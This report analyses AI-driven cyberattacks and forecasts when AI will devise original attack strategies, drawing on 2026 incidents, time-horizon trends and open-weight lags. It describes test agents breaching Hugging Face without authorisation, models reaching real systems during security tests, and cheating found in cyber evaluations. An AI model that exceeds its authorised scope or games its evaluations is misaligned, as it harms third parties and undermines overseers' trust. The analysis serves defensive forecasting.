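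The incident is therefore strong evidence that AI agents can devise and carry out an attack on a real company. It is much weaker evidence about how often they would do so in ordinary use, and it does not show that criminals can get the same results. OpenAI supplied the computing power, removed safeguards and used a model that outsiders could not obtain.

### Google's reports of autonomous attacks

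Google's public statements changed quickly during 2026. In April, Google had not yet widely seen large-scale attacks run entirely by agents, according to Mitchell's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). On 16 November, Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a few such attacks would justify the second. The November announcement also promotes Google's own AI security product.

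A case that Google described in September shows how easily automation can look like strategy. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* says that attackers used AI agents to "plan, build, and carry out" a mass theft of login details in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* adds that the attackers had already broken into the victim's cloud systems, and that prewritten playbooks guided what the agents did next. The agents solved technical problems without an operator, which is a form of refinement, but at least part of the strategy came from the playbooks.

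Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the threat report behind the November announcement, describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work autonomously. Its most striking case is the attack described in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The tools succeeded on their own, but they gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the flaws the tools exploited already had fixes.

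Looking for systems whose owners haven't installed an update is one of the oldest plans in cybercrime, and an AI system can follow it even when it writes and launches the exploit without human help. Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, explains that people still give AI tools a target and an objective, and that exposed login details and missing updates remain the best ways in. A planning agent then divides the work among other agents and makes some decisions about the attack, but the published accounts don't show that its plans differ from an ordinary criminal's.

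Anthropic called the 2025 campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Google's case is the first "fully automated" one. All three claims can be true because they refer to different things, and none is about the first new strategy devised by AI.

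### The campaigns in Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, investigated three sets of servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. It announced its findings in *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) on 23 October, after a series of data leaks from Japanese websites. The title means "not only ARTEX" and refers to an AI tool already linked to attacks in the region.

The three operations used AI very differently, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). In the most automated one, 44 agents shared the work, from first surveying a target to writing the final report. They checked 19 or more identifiable organisations for usable weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, but did not necessarily break into them. The reports on each organisation had the same format, which TrendAI took as a sign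 that a structured process had produced them. Agents can adapt within such a process, but the uniform reports suggest that the overall sequence was fixed.

People led the second operation, which lasted 24 days in August and September. AI helped them plan and build tools faster. They stole land records, emails and other data from one server that still had its default login details. They also wanted cheap access to the computing power that runs AI models. In the third operation, an experienced attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

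TrendAI concludes from three operations that AI has given attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". This describes automation without new strategy. TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator and could not tell which AI models they used.

A Japanese-led investigation found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October (The Straits Times, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*, 2026). Most hosted AI tools that searched for weaknesses and stole configuration files. Ken Sajo, an analyst, said AI attacks were still at an early stage and would become more sophisticated.

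Trend Micro's *TrendAI Reports Nation State Activity in H1 2026 APT Activity Roundup* (2026) describes an AI agent that surveyed a network and moved through it on its own in the first half of the year. This resembles what the Astra models did in AISI's tests, but the roundup does not show that the agent's route or plan was new.

The incidents differ most in who made the plan:

| Attack | Who chose the goal | Who made the plan | What was new |
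|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | People | People set the outline, Claude filled in details | How much of the work AI did |
| Hugging Face intrusion | People set the test, agents chose the target | The agents | Several flaws and the overall plan |
| Theft of login details, reported by Google in September | Apparently people | Largely people, through playbooks | The speed |
| "Fully automated" attack, reported by Google in November | People | Unclear | Exploits written and launched without a person |
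| Japan, 44 agents | People | Apparently a fixed process, with details left to agents | The degree of automation |
| Japan, 24-day operation | People | People, with AI help | Little |
| Japan, six campaigns | People | People | Little |

### How investigators can tell who made the plan

These judgements depend on what investigators could see, and victims see very little of an attacker's planning. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system had attacked it, but misjudged the circumstances. It suggested that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a commercial model with bypassed safeguards, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. According to OpenAI, the clues Hugging Face found included the network name of an OpenAI service, which helped link the intrusion to the test once the two companies compared findings.

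OpenAI was also slow to make the connection, though it had far more information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A monitoring tool had alerted the company to unusual activity by test agents as early as 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue.

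Investigators sometimes infer AI involvement from the attacker's code. In May 2026, Google announced the first case it had found of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Threat Tracking Report*, Google based this on traces in the code and said that Anthropic's Mythos had not produced the exploit. A criminal group planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that discovering it early may have prevented the attack. Traces like these can show that AI helped write a program but not whether AI also devised the attack, and an attacker can remove them by editing the code.

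TrendAI had better evidence because the attackers had left their servers exposed, with target lists, logs and command histories on them. But this method finds only careless attackers. Google's November case has a similar bias, since noisy attacks are easier to notice. Crude automated attacks are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record compared with careful ones. This makes the absence of AI systems that devise their own strategies weak evidence against their existence, though it doesn't show that they exist.

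The best evidence of whether an AI devised an attack strategy itself is a record of what people told it and how it reasoned. OpenAI had such a record for the Hugging Face intrusion because it was running the agents. Anthropic could see how the espionage group used Claude but not what the group did with other tools. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on private machines, no developer has a record.

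Safeguards can also hinder investigators. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

### What the national figures count

The NCSC's annual review gives a broader picture than a handful of well-known cases. It covers September 2025 to August 2026, when the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in Britain, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*. Of these, 337 needed the agency's support and 80 were nationally significant. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways:

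- exploiting an application that is accessible from the internet
- phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages
- misusing valid accounts
- exploiting services meant for remote access

Figures like these could easily miss a strategy devised by AI, because they record how an attack began, not who planned it or what happened next. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the best-documented case of AI agents making their own plan, the agents used valid accounts and flaws in a service that processed data from the public. The same attack on a large British organisation would probably have been counted in the 88%.

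The review's period also ended on 31 August, three days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the figures can't reflect any effect of that release. They leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. The other 12% isn't a count of new strategies, since an incident can fall outside these four categories and still be ordinary.

Kidwai reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month around the same time a year earlier. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count doesn't show who found the flaws, and attackers can use a newly discovered flaw as part of an existing strategy.

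The NCSC's figures still help to judge claims about how much has changed. If AI had already led many attackers to break in by unfamiliar methods, the four familiar ones would probably account for less than 88% of incidents. The figures also show where defences fail most often, and an attacker with an original plan still has to get in somewhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used exposed login details, as many human attackers do.

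The mix of familiar methods can change quickly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* examined some of the 2025 intrusions into customers' systems. Flaws in other companies' software accounted for 2.9% of initial break-ins in the first half of the year and 44.5% in the second, while the share that began with weak or missing login details fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Google Cloud suggests that attackers were choosing faster, more automated ways in. Most of the attacks on software running on its main computing services used flaws that were already publicly known, so even this large change did not require a new kind of attack.

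## How fast the measured ability is growing

The public record of real attacks is too patchy to show how fast AI is improving, so forecasters rely mostly on tests. They especially use the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The research non-profit METR introduced this measure in 2025, mainly for software work, and other groups have since applied it to cyberattacks.

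### How researchers build a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task at which an AI system's success rate falls to half.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three experts need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is:

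p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^k)

Here p(L) is the chance that the model completes a task of length L, H is its 50% horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals H, the chance is one half, whatever the value of k.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that in METR's data it is about two doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, or roughly a quarter as long, which corresponds to k = 1 in the formula. A model with a 50% horizon of three hours would complete 45-minute tasks 80% of the time, but it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of less than two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

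The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The horizon is also an average. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Estimates of the doubling time

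If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows according to this formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon at the starting date, H(t) is the horizon t months later, and d is the doubling time in months. A three-hour horizon that doubles every six months reaches 12 hours after a year.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on leading models since late 2024 and an 80% success rate. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

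A different method also shows a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). Both were probably ahead, but the size of each lead is uncertain.

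Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, made a separate estimate using 291 tasks, for which ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes a doubling time of 9.8 months for leading models since 2019 and 5.7 months for those since 2024. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

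Horizons from different studies don't form a single trend. Peters (2025) measured a doubling time of about five months in mid-2025, but a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would take about five doublings in eight months, or one every seven weeks, which is far faster than either study found. The two studies' doubling times agree much better than their horizons do. Peters ran each task only once and relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate human times, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

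Even the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

| Estimate | Main type of task | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Cyber | 50% | Not stated | About 5 months |
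| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Not stated | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, early 2026 | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | About 6.5 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | About 2.9 months |

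Both Lyptus and METR get a much shorter doubling time when they leave out older models. This suggests that progress has sped up, but a shorter period contains fewer models, so one or two strong releases can change the result. The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once developers can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

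AISI's newest estimate, from July 2026, suggests the opposite. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with its usual 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower budget was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. As of late October, AISI had not listed a newer horizon estimate on its blog, so its published trend does not include GPT-6 Astra.

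### From three hours to a 40-hour task

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a cyber task that takes an expert 40 hours, or a full working week. Rearranging the growth formula gives the waiting time:

t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

The horizon has to double 3.74 times to grow from three hours to 40. This would take about 21 months if each doubling takes 5.7 months, and about 37 months if each takes 9.8. Both models with three-hour horizons came out in February 2026, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in November 2027 at the faster rate and in March 2029 at the slower one.

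Other reasonable assumptions change the answer just as much. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the model's token budget from two million to ten million. A forecaster could also require 80% reliability, which adds two doublings if the ratio Ord describes for software tasks also holds for cyber tasks.

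| Starting 50% horizon in February 2026 | Required success rate on the 40-hour task | Date with 5.7-month doubling | Date with 9.8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 50% | November 2027 | March 2029 |
| 10.5 hours | 50% | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| 3 hours | 80% | November 2028 | October 2030 |

The original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), also gave a wide range. It extrapolated to software tasks that take a person a month of work and estimated that AI would be able to do them between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the faster growth of 2024–2025 continued.

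Models have since progressed faster than the three-hour starting point implied. Doubling every 5.7 months from there, the horizon should reach 20 hours around June 2027. By May 2026, about a year earlier, the later version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones", a range that would take an expert about 20 hours, in most of its attempts. But AISI's token budget was 50 times Lyptus's standard one, and a single range is a much narrower test than 291 tasks.

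AISI's July results also suggest that the 50% horizon may already have passed 40 hours. The leading 80% horizon was roughly 14 hours with 50 million tokens, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 56 hours by Ord's ratio. But the longest task in AISI's collection in May took 12 hours, so even the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy about a year before the earlier of the two original dates. But AISI has not published how long an expert would need to complete it. GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours is the model's own time, so it doesn't show that the model completed a task that would take an expert 40 hours.

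November 2027 therefore looks too late for undefended tasks with a generous token budget, and March 2029 is hard to justify. The 2027 date could still be about right for a model limited to two million tokens, but an attacker has little reason to accept that limit. Faulty assumptions are easier to find with this method than in forecasts based on expert judgement, and here the assumed token budget probably accounts for a large part of the error.

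### What distorts the estimates

Token limits make models look weaker, especially on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A 40-hour task would then need about 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, which already takes millions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For one recent model, raising the limit to 50 million increased the 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours.

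Tests also lose precision when models *saturate* them, which means succeeding at nearly every task. Researchers then can't tell how much harder the tasks would have to be before the models failed. In May, AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

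When there are few failures to learn from, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20% but affected older models less. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The people it timed were new to the work, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

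AISI's short tasks have no defenders, so a failed attempt uses tokens but doesn't alert anyone. This makes the estimate overstate how well AI systems would do in real attacks, whereas token limits make it understate their ability. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, where success is harder to define, and most real intrusions are messy.

Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR checks successful runs for shortcuts and has people review the suspicious ones, but testers can correct scores only for the cheating they notice.

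These errors don't simply cancel out. Raising the token budget gives a better measure of what a model can do on an undefended system, but it doesn't measure how much of that the model could still do on a defended one.

### Why a longer horizon is not evidence of novelty

Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic high jump with a height of 2.24 metres by going over the bar backwards, a technique most of his rivals had never used. Many athletes have since jumped higher with the same technique, and a list of their heights doesn't show which of them invented anything.

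A time horizon has the same limitation. It is based on whether a model finished a task and how long a person would have needed. That length doesn't show how much originality the task required, because a 40-hour task may consist of familiar steps and an original idea may take ten minutes. METR's tasks are also well specified, with success criteria that software can check. Part of planning an attack is choosing a goal and deciding what counts as reaching it, which the model doesn't have to do in these tasks.

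Long tasks test some of the abilities that planning requires. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a group could split them up and solve them separately. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals another problem. Models that succeed at such tasks must keep track of what they have tried and change their approach, so a growing horizon is good evidence of better refinement. To predict from this when AI will devise new strategies on its own, a forecaster has to assume that originality improves along with persistence, which neither AISI's data nor Lyptus's can test.

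### How far open-weight models trail

Closed models have all the longest time horizons, and their developers control access, so anyone who wants similar ability without safeguards has to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months by matching each open-weight model with closed models that had similar results and comparing their release dates.

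AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges, which involve long attacks. The short tasks ranged from problems for people with little security knowledge to ones that usually require more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, four months after the closed model it matched on the short tasks and almost seven months after the one it matched on the cyber ranges. The spread of four to seven months therefore mostly reflects the difference between short tasks and long attacks. For whole attacks, seven months is the better starting point, although the evidence for it is weaker.

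The same difference is larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. It trailed by five months on the short tasks, but on "The Last Ones" it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it came out.

Other tests give different lags. Lyptus estimated that GLM-5, a slightly older model, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. That is one doubling time in Lyptus's recent trend, so GLM-5's horizon was about half theirs. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Those skills are only part of an attack, so an open-weight model can nearly match the leading models at finding flaws and still be months behind at exploiting them.

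To estimate when open-weight models will gain an ability, a forecaster adds the shortest and longest plausible lags to the date when closed models gain it. If closed models reached a 40-hour horizon in November 2027, open-weight models would follow between March and June 2028. If closed models reached it in March 2029, the range would be July to October 2029. The full forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2029, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about when closed models will reach the 40-hour horizon.

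GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, came out in September 2026. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, one with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. With the lag of six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025, it would appear between March and July 2027. Both ranges assume that open-weight developers can match the recent jumps as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

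"The Last Ones" provides a partial check on this method. Mythos Preview first completed the range in April 2026, so the method predicted that open-weight models would do so between August and November. Kimi K3 completed it in July, days before its developer was due to release the weights. But Kimi K3 finished less often than the first version of Mythos Preview, and CAISI reported that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest closed models averaged 20. The method predicted the first success slightly too late, but predicting equal ability by July would have been too optimistic.

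The lag behind closed models may shrink further. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that by the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had completed any operation in its CyScenarioBench test. Closed models began to do so in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed within months. Irregular thinks the lag may be shrinking on some long tasks, though closed models remain more reliable.

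*Distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may partly explain why open-weight developers catch up so quickly. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of distilling from Anthropic. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If these claims are true, closed developers could lengthen the lag by making their outputs harder to collect. Closed developers could also shorten the measured lag by releasing their own models later, even if open-weight models stayed the same, because AISI counts from release dates.

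A model that stays six months behind the leading model can still fall further behind in ability if growth speeds up. Its horizon is about 59% of the leading model's when horizons double every eight months, but only 41% when they double every 4.7 months.

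## Arguments for an early or a late shift

Trend lines show the length of tasks a model can finish, but not when it will plan an original attack. Forecasters estimate that timing using arguments about how planning works, what attackers want and how defenders will respond. Two models have already found their own way through Zero Energy, so these arguments now mostly concern defended networks and real attackers.

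### The component argument

The main argument for an early shift can be set out like this:

1. Devising an attack strategy takes several abilities, such as finding relevant facts, condensing them and refining a plan.
2. These abilities are improving together, because the same general-purpose models supply all of them.
3. Software can check success in much of the work, so developers can train models on it by trial and reward.
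4. Many copies of a model can search at the same time.
5. Therefore, AI systems will soon devise strategies of their own.

Several sources support parts of this argument. Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote on Schneier on Security in 2025 that AI agents already rivalled elite human hackers in sophistication, which somewhat overstated the agents' abilities at the time. The Frontier Model Forum supports the second premise by noting that Anthropic's Mythos, a general-purpose model, was the first to complete every task in CyBench. The average score on AISI's expert-level single tasks rose from 52.4% for GPT-5.4 to 71.4% for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

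The third premise is central in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, by Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026). They argue that cyber ranges suit reinforcement learning because an exploit either works or fails, and that such training could lead models to strategies that people have never documented. They also list three obstacles: good records of complex real attacks are scarce, agents handle specialist security tools poorly, and attackers' methods change in ways the training data doesn't cover.

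In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) agrees that finding and exploiting flaws gives clear, immediate results. But Withers considers it much harder to tell automatically whether one step of an intrusion has brought the attacker closer to the goal. If Withers is right, developers can more easily train a model to make individual moves than to plan an intrusion. Withers suggests that models could partly compensate by reading a network's responses and judging their own progress.

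The fourth premise holds best when a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A thousand copies of a model can study a program in private without alerting anyone, but they would probably be noticed if they tried out ideas on a monitored network. Copies of the same model may also share blind spots, in which case the thousandth adds very little.

### Whether good components add up to good strategy

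The shift could come late even if all four premises are true, because a system that is good at each part of a job can still be bad at doing the whole job.

Suppose a plan succeeds only if five independent abilities all work. If each works 80% of the time, the plan succeeds about 33% of the time, and raising each to 95% increases that to about 77%. A moderate improvement in each ability can therefore more than double the plan's success rate, which favours an early shift.

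But suppose one ability stays at 52%, GPT-6 Astra's average on Irregular's evasion tasks. The plan then can't succeed more than 52% of the time, even if the other four abilities become perfect. These numbers are only illustrative, because a score on short tasks isn't the chance of staying hidden in a real attack. Withers similarly expects the greatest effect to come when AI can automate the last and most difficult steps.

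The test results are consistent with this. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level single tasks but completed the range "The Last Ones" in only three of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed that range on average but never solved Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra then solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Sol's results gave little sign of this, so whole plans can start to work quite suddenly once a model has the last ability they need. However, the Zero Energy network had no security team, so weak evasion didn't matter.

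The missing ability may be judgement about which approach to use. Withers notes that in DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems, being able to choose an approach to suit the circumstances often mattered more than any particular skill.

A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen is a small example of poor judgement by AI models. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all the models scored close to the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but nine leading models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large, widely used piece of software. One of them analysed the faulty component correctly, then decided it was safe. The firm also reports that Anthropic's models spotted the flaw and that Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it, which is hard to reconcile with nine zeros. The result also concerns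 a single flaw, and GPT-6 Astra has since found several unknown flaws in Irregular's tests.

The component argument is good evidence of an early shift on undefended networks, where its prediction has largely come true. On defended networks, the argument also depends on evasion and judgement improving, and evasion scores have barely changed so far.

### The invention objection

Some critics think that no amount of progress of this kind will produce original strategies. They argue that language models learn from what people have written and only recombine it, so they may carry out known strategies very well but won't originate any.

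Clive Robinson, a reader who commented on the essay by Schneier, Adkins and Evron, accepted that AI could do known things faster and on a larger scale, but denied that language models can reason. He described the result as "a computer doing by brute force already known attacks". Withers takes a milder view, listing reliance on memorisation and difficulty with unfamiliar situations among the weaknesses of AI models in 2025. Better models could make those claims out of date, whereas Robinson's objection applies to language models in general.

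Mathematics is a good test of the objection, because a proof of an open problem can't have been copied from a known solution. AI solved several such problems in 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Claude built a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

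OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A model that could only repeat the views in its training data would be unlikely to prove them wrong.

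Even these proofs probably combine older ideas, but so do most human proofs and most human attack strategies. If recombining old ideas can settle a question that specialists couldn't answer for decades, then the fact that a model recombines old ideas doesn't show that it can't devise a new attack strategy.

Some of AI's progress in mathematics does look more like what Robinson describes. AI-assisted searches in 2026 found elliptic curves (a type of equation) with record "ranks", but they used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. A cyberattack can likewise succeed without a new strategy.

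### From mathematics to a hidden opponent

Solving an open mathematical problem resembles carrying out an attack in one important way, since both require finding a method to reach a set goal. Most other conditions are easier in mathematics. The problem is stated in full and doesn't change during the work, and failed attempts stay private. An intruder starts with little information about the network and may face defenders who try to mislead or remove it.

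Games come closer to this situation. Withers notes that AI systems trained by reinforcement learning approached human level at StarCraft and Dota, video games in which players have limited information about their opponents. But games have fixed rules, a limited range of actions and a score that shows who is ahead. A real network has countless possible configurations, and an intruder may not know whether the security team has already noticed the intrusion.

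The evidence that AI can handle hidden information is much better than the evidence that it can handle an active opponent. In AISI's Zero Energy range, the Astra models navigated an unfamiliar network on their own, but nobody was monitoring it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got far into a monitored company, but the monitoring detected them.

The mathematical results are therefore evidence against the claim that AI can't originate anything, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can outwit a security team. A model might be excellent at finding a clever attack route and still be unable to judge when to hold back to avoid detection.

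### The incentive argument

The incentive argument accepts that AI may be able to invent strategies but expects attackers to make little use of this:

1. Attackers prefer the cheapest method that works.
2. Familiar methods still work against many targets.
3. New strategies cost more to develop and are less certain to succeed.
4. Therefore, the use of AI-devised strategies will lag behind the ability to devise them.

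Britain's NCSC has described attacks that fit this argument. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) explains that the AI tools behind this autumn's attacks give a typical attacker no new capability. Martin reports that the tools' advantages are speed, exhaustive searching, immediate learning from failures and low running costs. The agency thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

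The NCSC's forecasts support the same conclusion. In 2025, it expected AI to improve existing methods up to 2027 "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

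Zhuo and colleagues explain the economics. They consider a criminal who wants the largest total profit from many victims and doesn't care which of them pay. For this criminal, an attempt is worthwhile if

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the average gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token attempt at an AISI cyber range cost just $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. At that price, and ignoring all other costs, a criminal who gains $1,000 from each success breaks even with one success in about 840 attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro did fairly badly on AISI's range, but a business that can afford 839 failures doesn't need a brilliant model, or an original plan.

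In the same paper, from February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents can carry out entire attacks faster and more effectively than people, even if the agents don't routinely discover zero-days. Their only source for this claim is an explainer by the security company CrowdStrike, not an experiment. The concession about zero-days was soon outdated, since Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them by April. But their main point still holds, because speed and low cost make familiar attacks more damaging whether or not AI can find new flaws.

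AI agents may use easy methods even when they aren't working for a criminal. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A capable model doesn't need a new technique when an exposed login works, so these incidents are weak evidence that the models couldn't have devised one.

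### Why incentives may not delay the shift for long

The weakest premise is that new strategies cost more. Zhuo and colleagues point out that criminals have relied on generic methods such as ransomware because tailoring an attack to each victim took too much skilled labour. If an AI agent can cheaply study each victim and adjust the plan, tailored attacks may become more profitable than generic ones. Real adaptation to an unfamiliar target is a modest form of novelty, so the same economics could speed up its arrival while delaying entirely new kinds of attack.

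Incentives also differ between attackers. A criminal can move on when a target is too difficult, but an intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's documents can't. Withers also gives good reasons for states to hand over the planning to AI systems. Sophisticated operations can take months to prepare, which makes it hard to have an attack ready when a government wants it. In highly secured networks, contact between the intruding software and its operators gives defenders a chance to detect the intrusion, and a system that can adapt its own plan needs less contact. These are reasons for states to want autonomous systems, but not necessarily systems that devise new strategies.

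Attackers might also avoid AI because it is unreliable. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and other criminal tools were unreliable at first but spread anyway because they were cheap. The comparison works for mass crime but less well for espionage, where one clumsy action can expose an operation that took a year to prepare.

The incentive argument is therefore convincing for typical attacks but weak for the first attack that uses a new strategy. A single well-funded group with a difficult target could use such a strategy years before it becomes common, and the public might not hear about it.

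### The defence argument

AI also helps defenders, which could postpone successful attacks:

1. The models that find flaws for attackers can find them for defenders.
2. Defenders can examine their own systems first and share the repairs.
3. Defenders can change the target, which can ruin a plan that depended on its old design.
4. Therefore, AI-devised strategies will succeed against hardened targets later than tests suggest.

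Practical experience supports the first two premises. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of the institute's own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Martin reports that software makers issued security updates at record rates in the months after the Five Eyes warning in June, and that by late September nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. But the NCSC reported its marked rise in AI-assisted attacks two months later.

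Withers adds that defenders can pool information about threats, which attackers often can't do because they work in secret. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits. Schneier, Adkins and Evron imagine that networks will eventually find and repair their own flaws without waiting for the software's maker. They call their predictions speculation.

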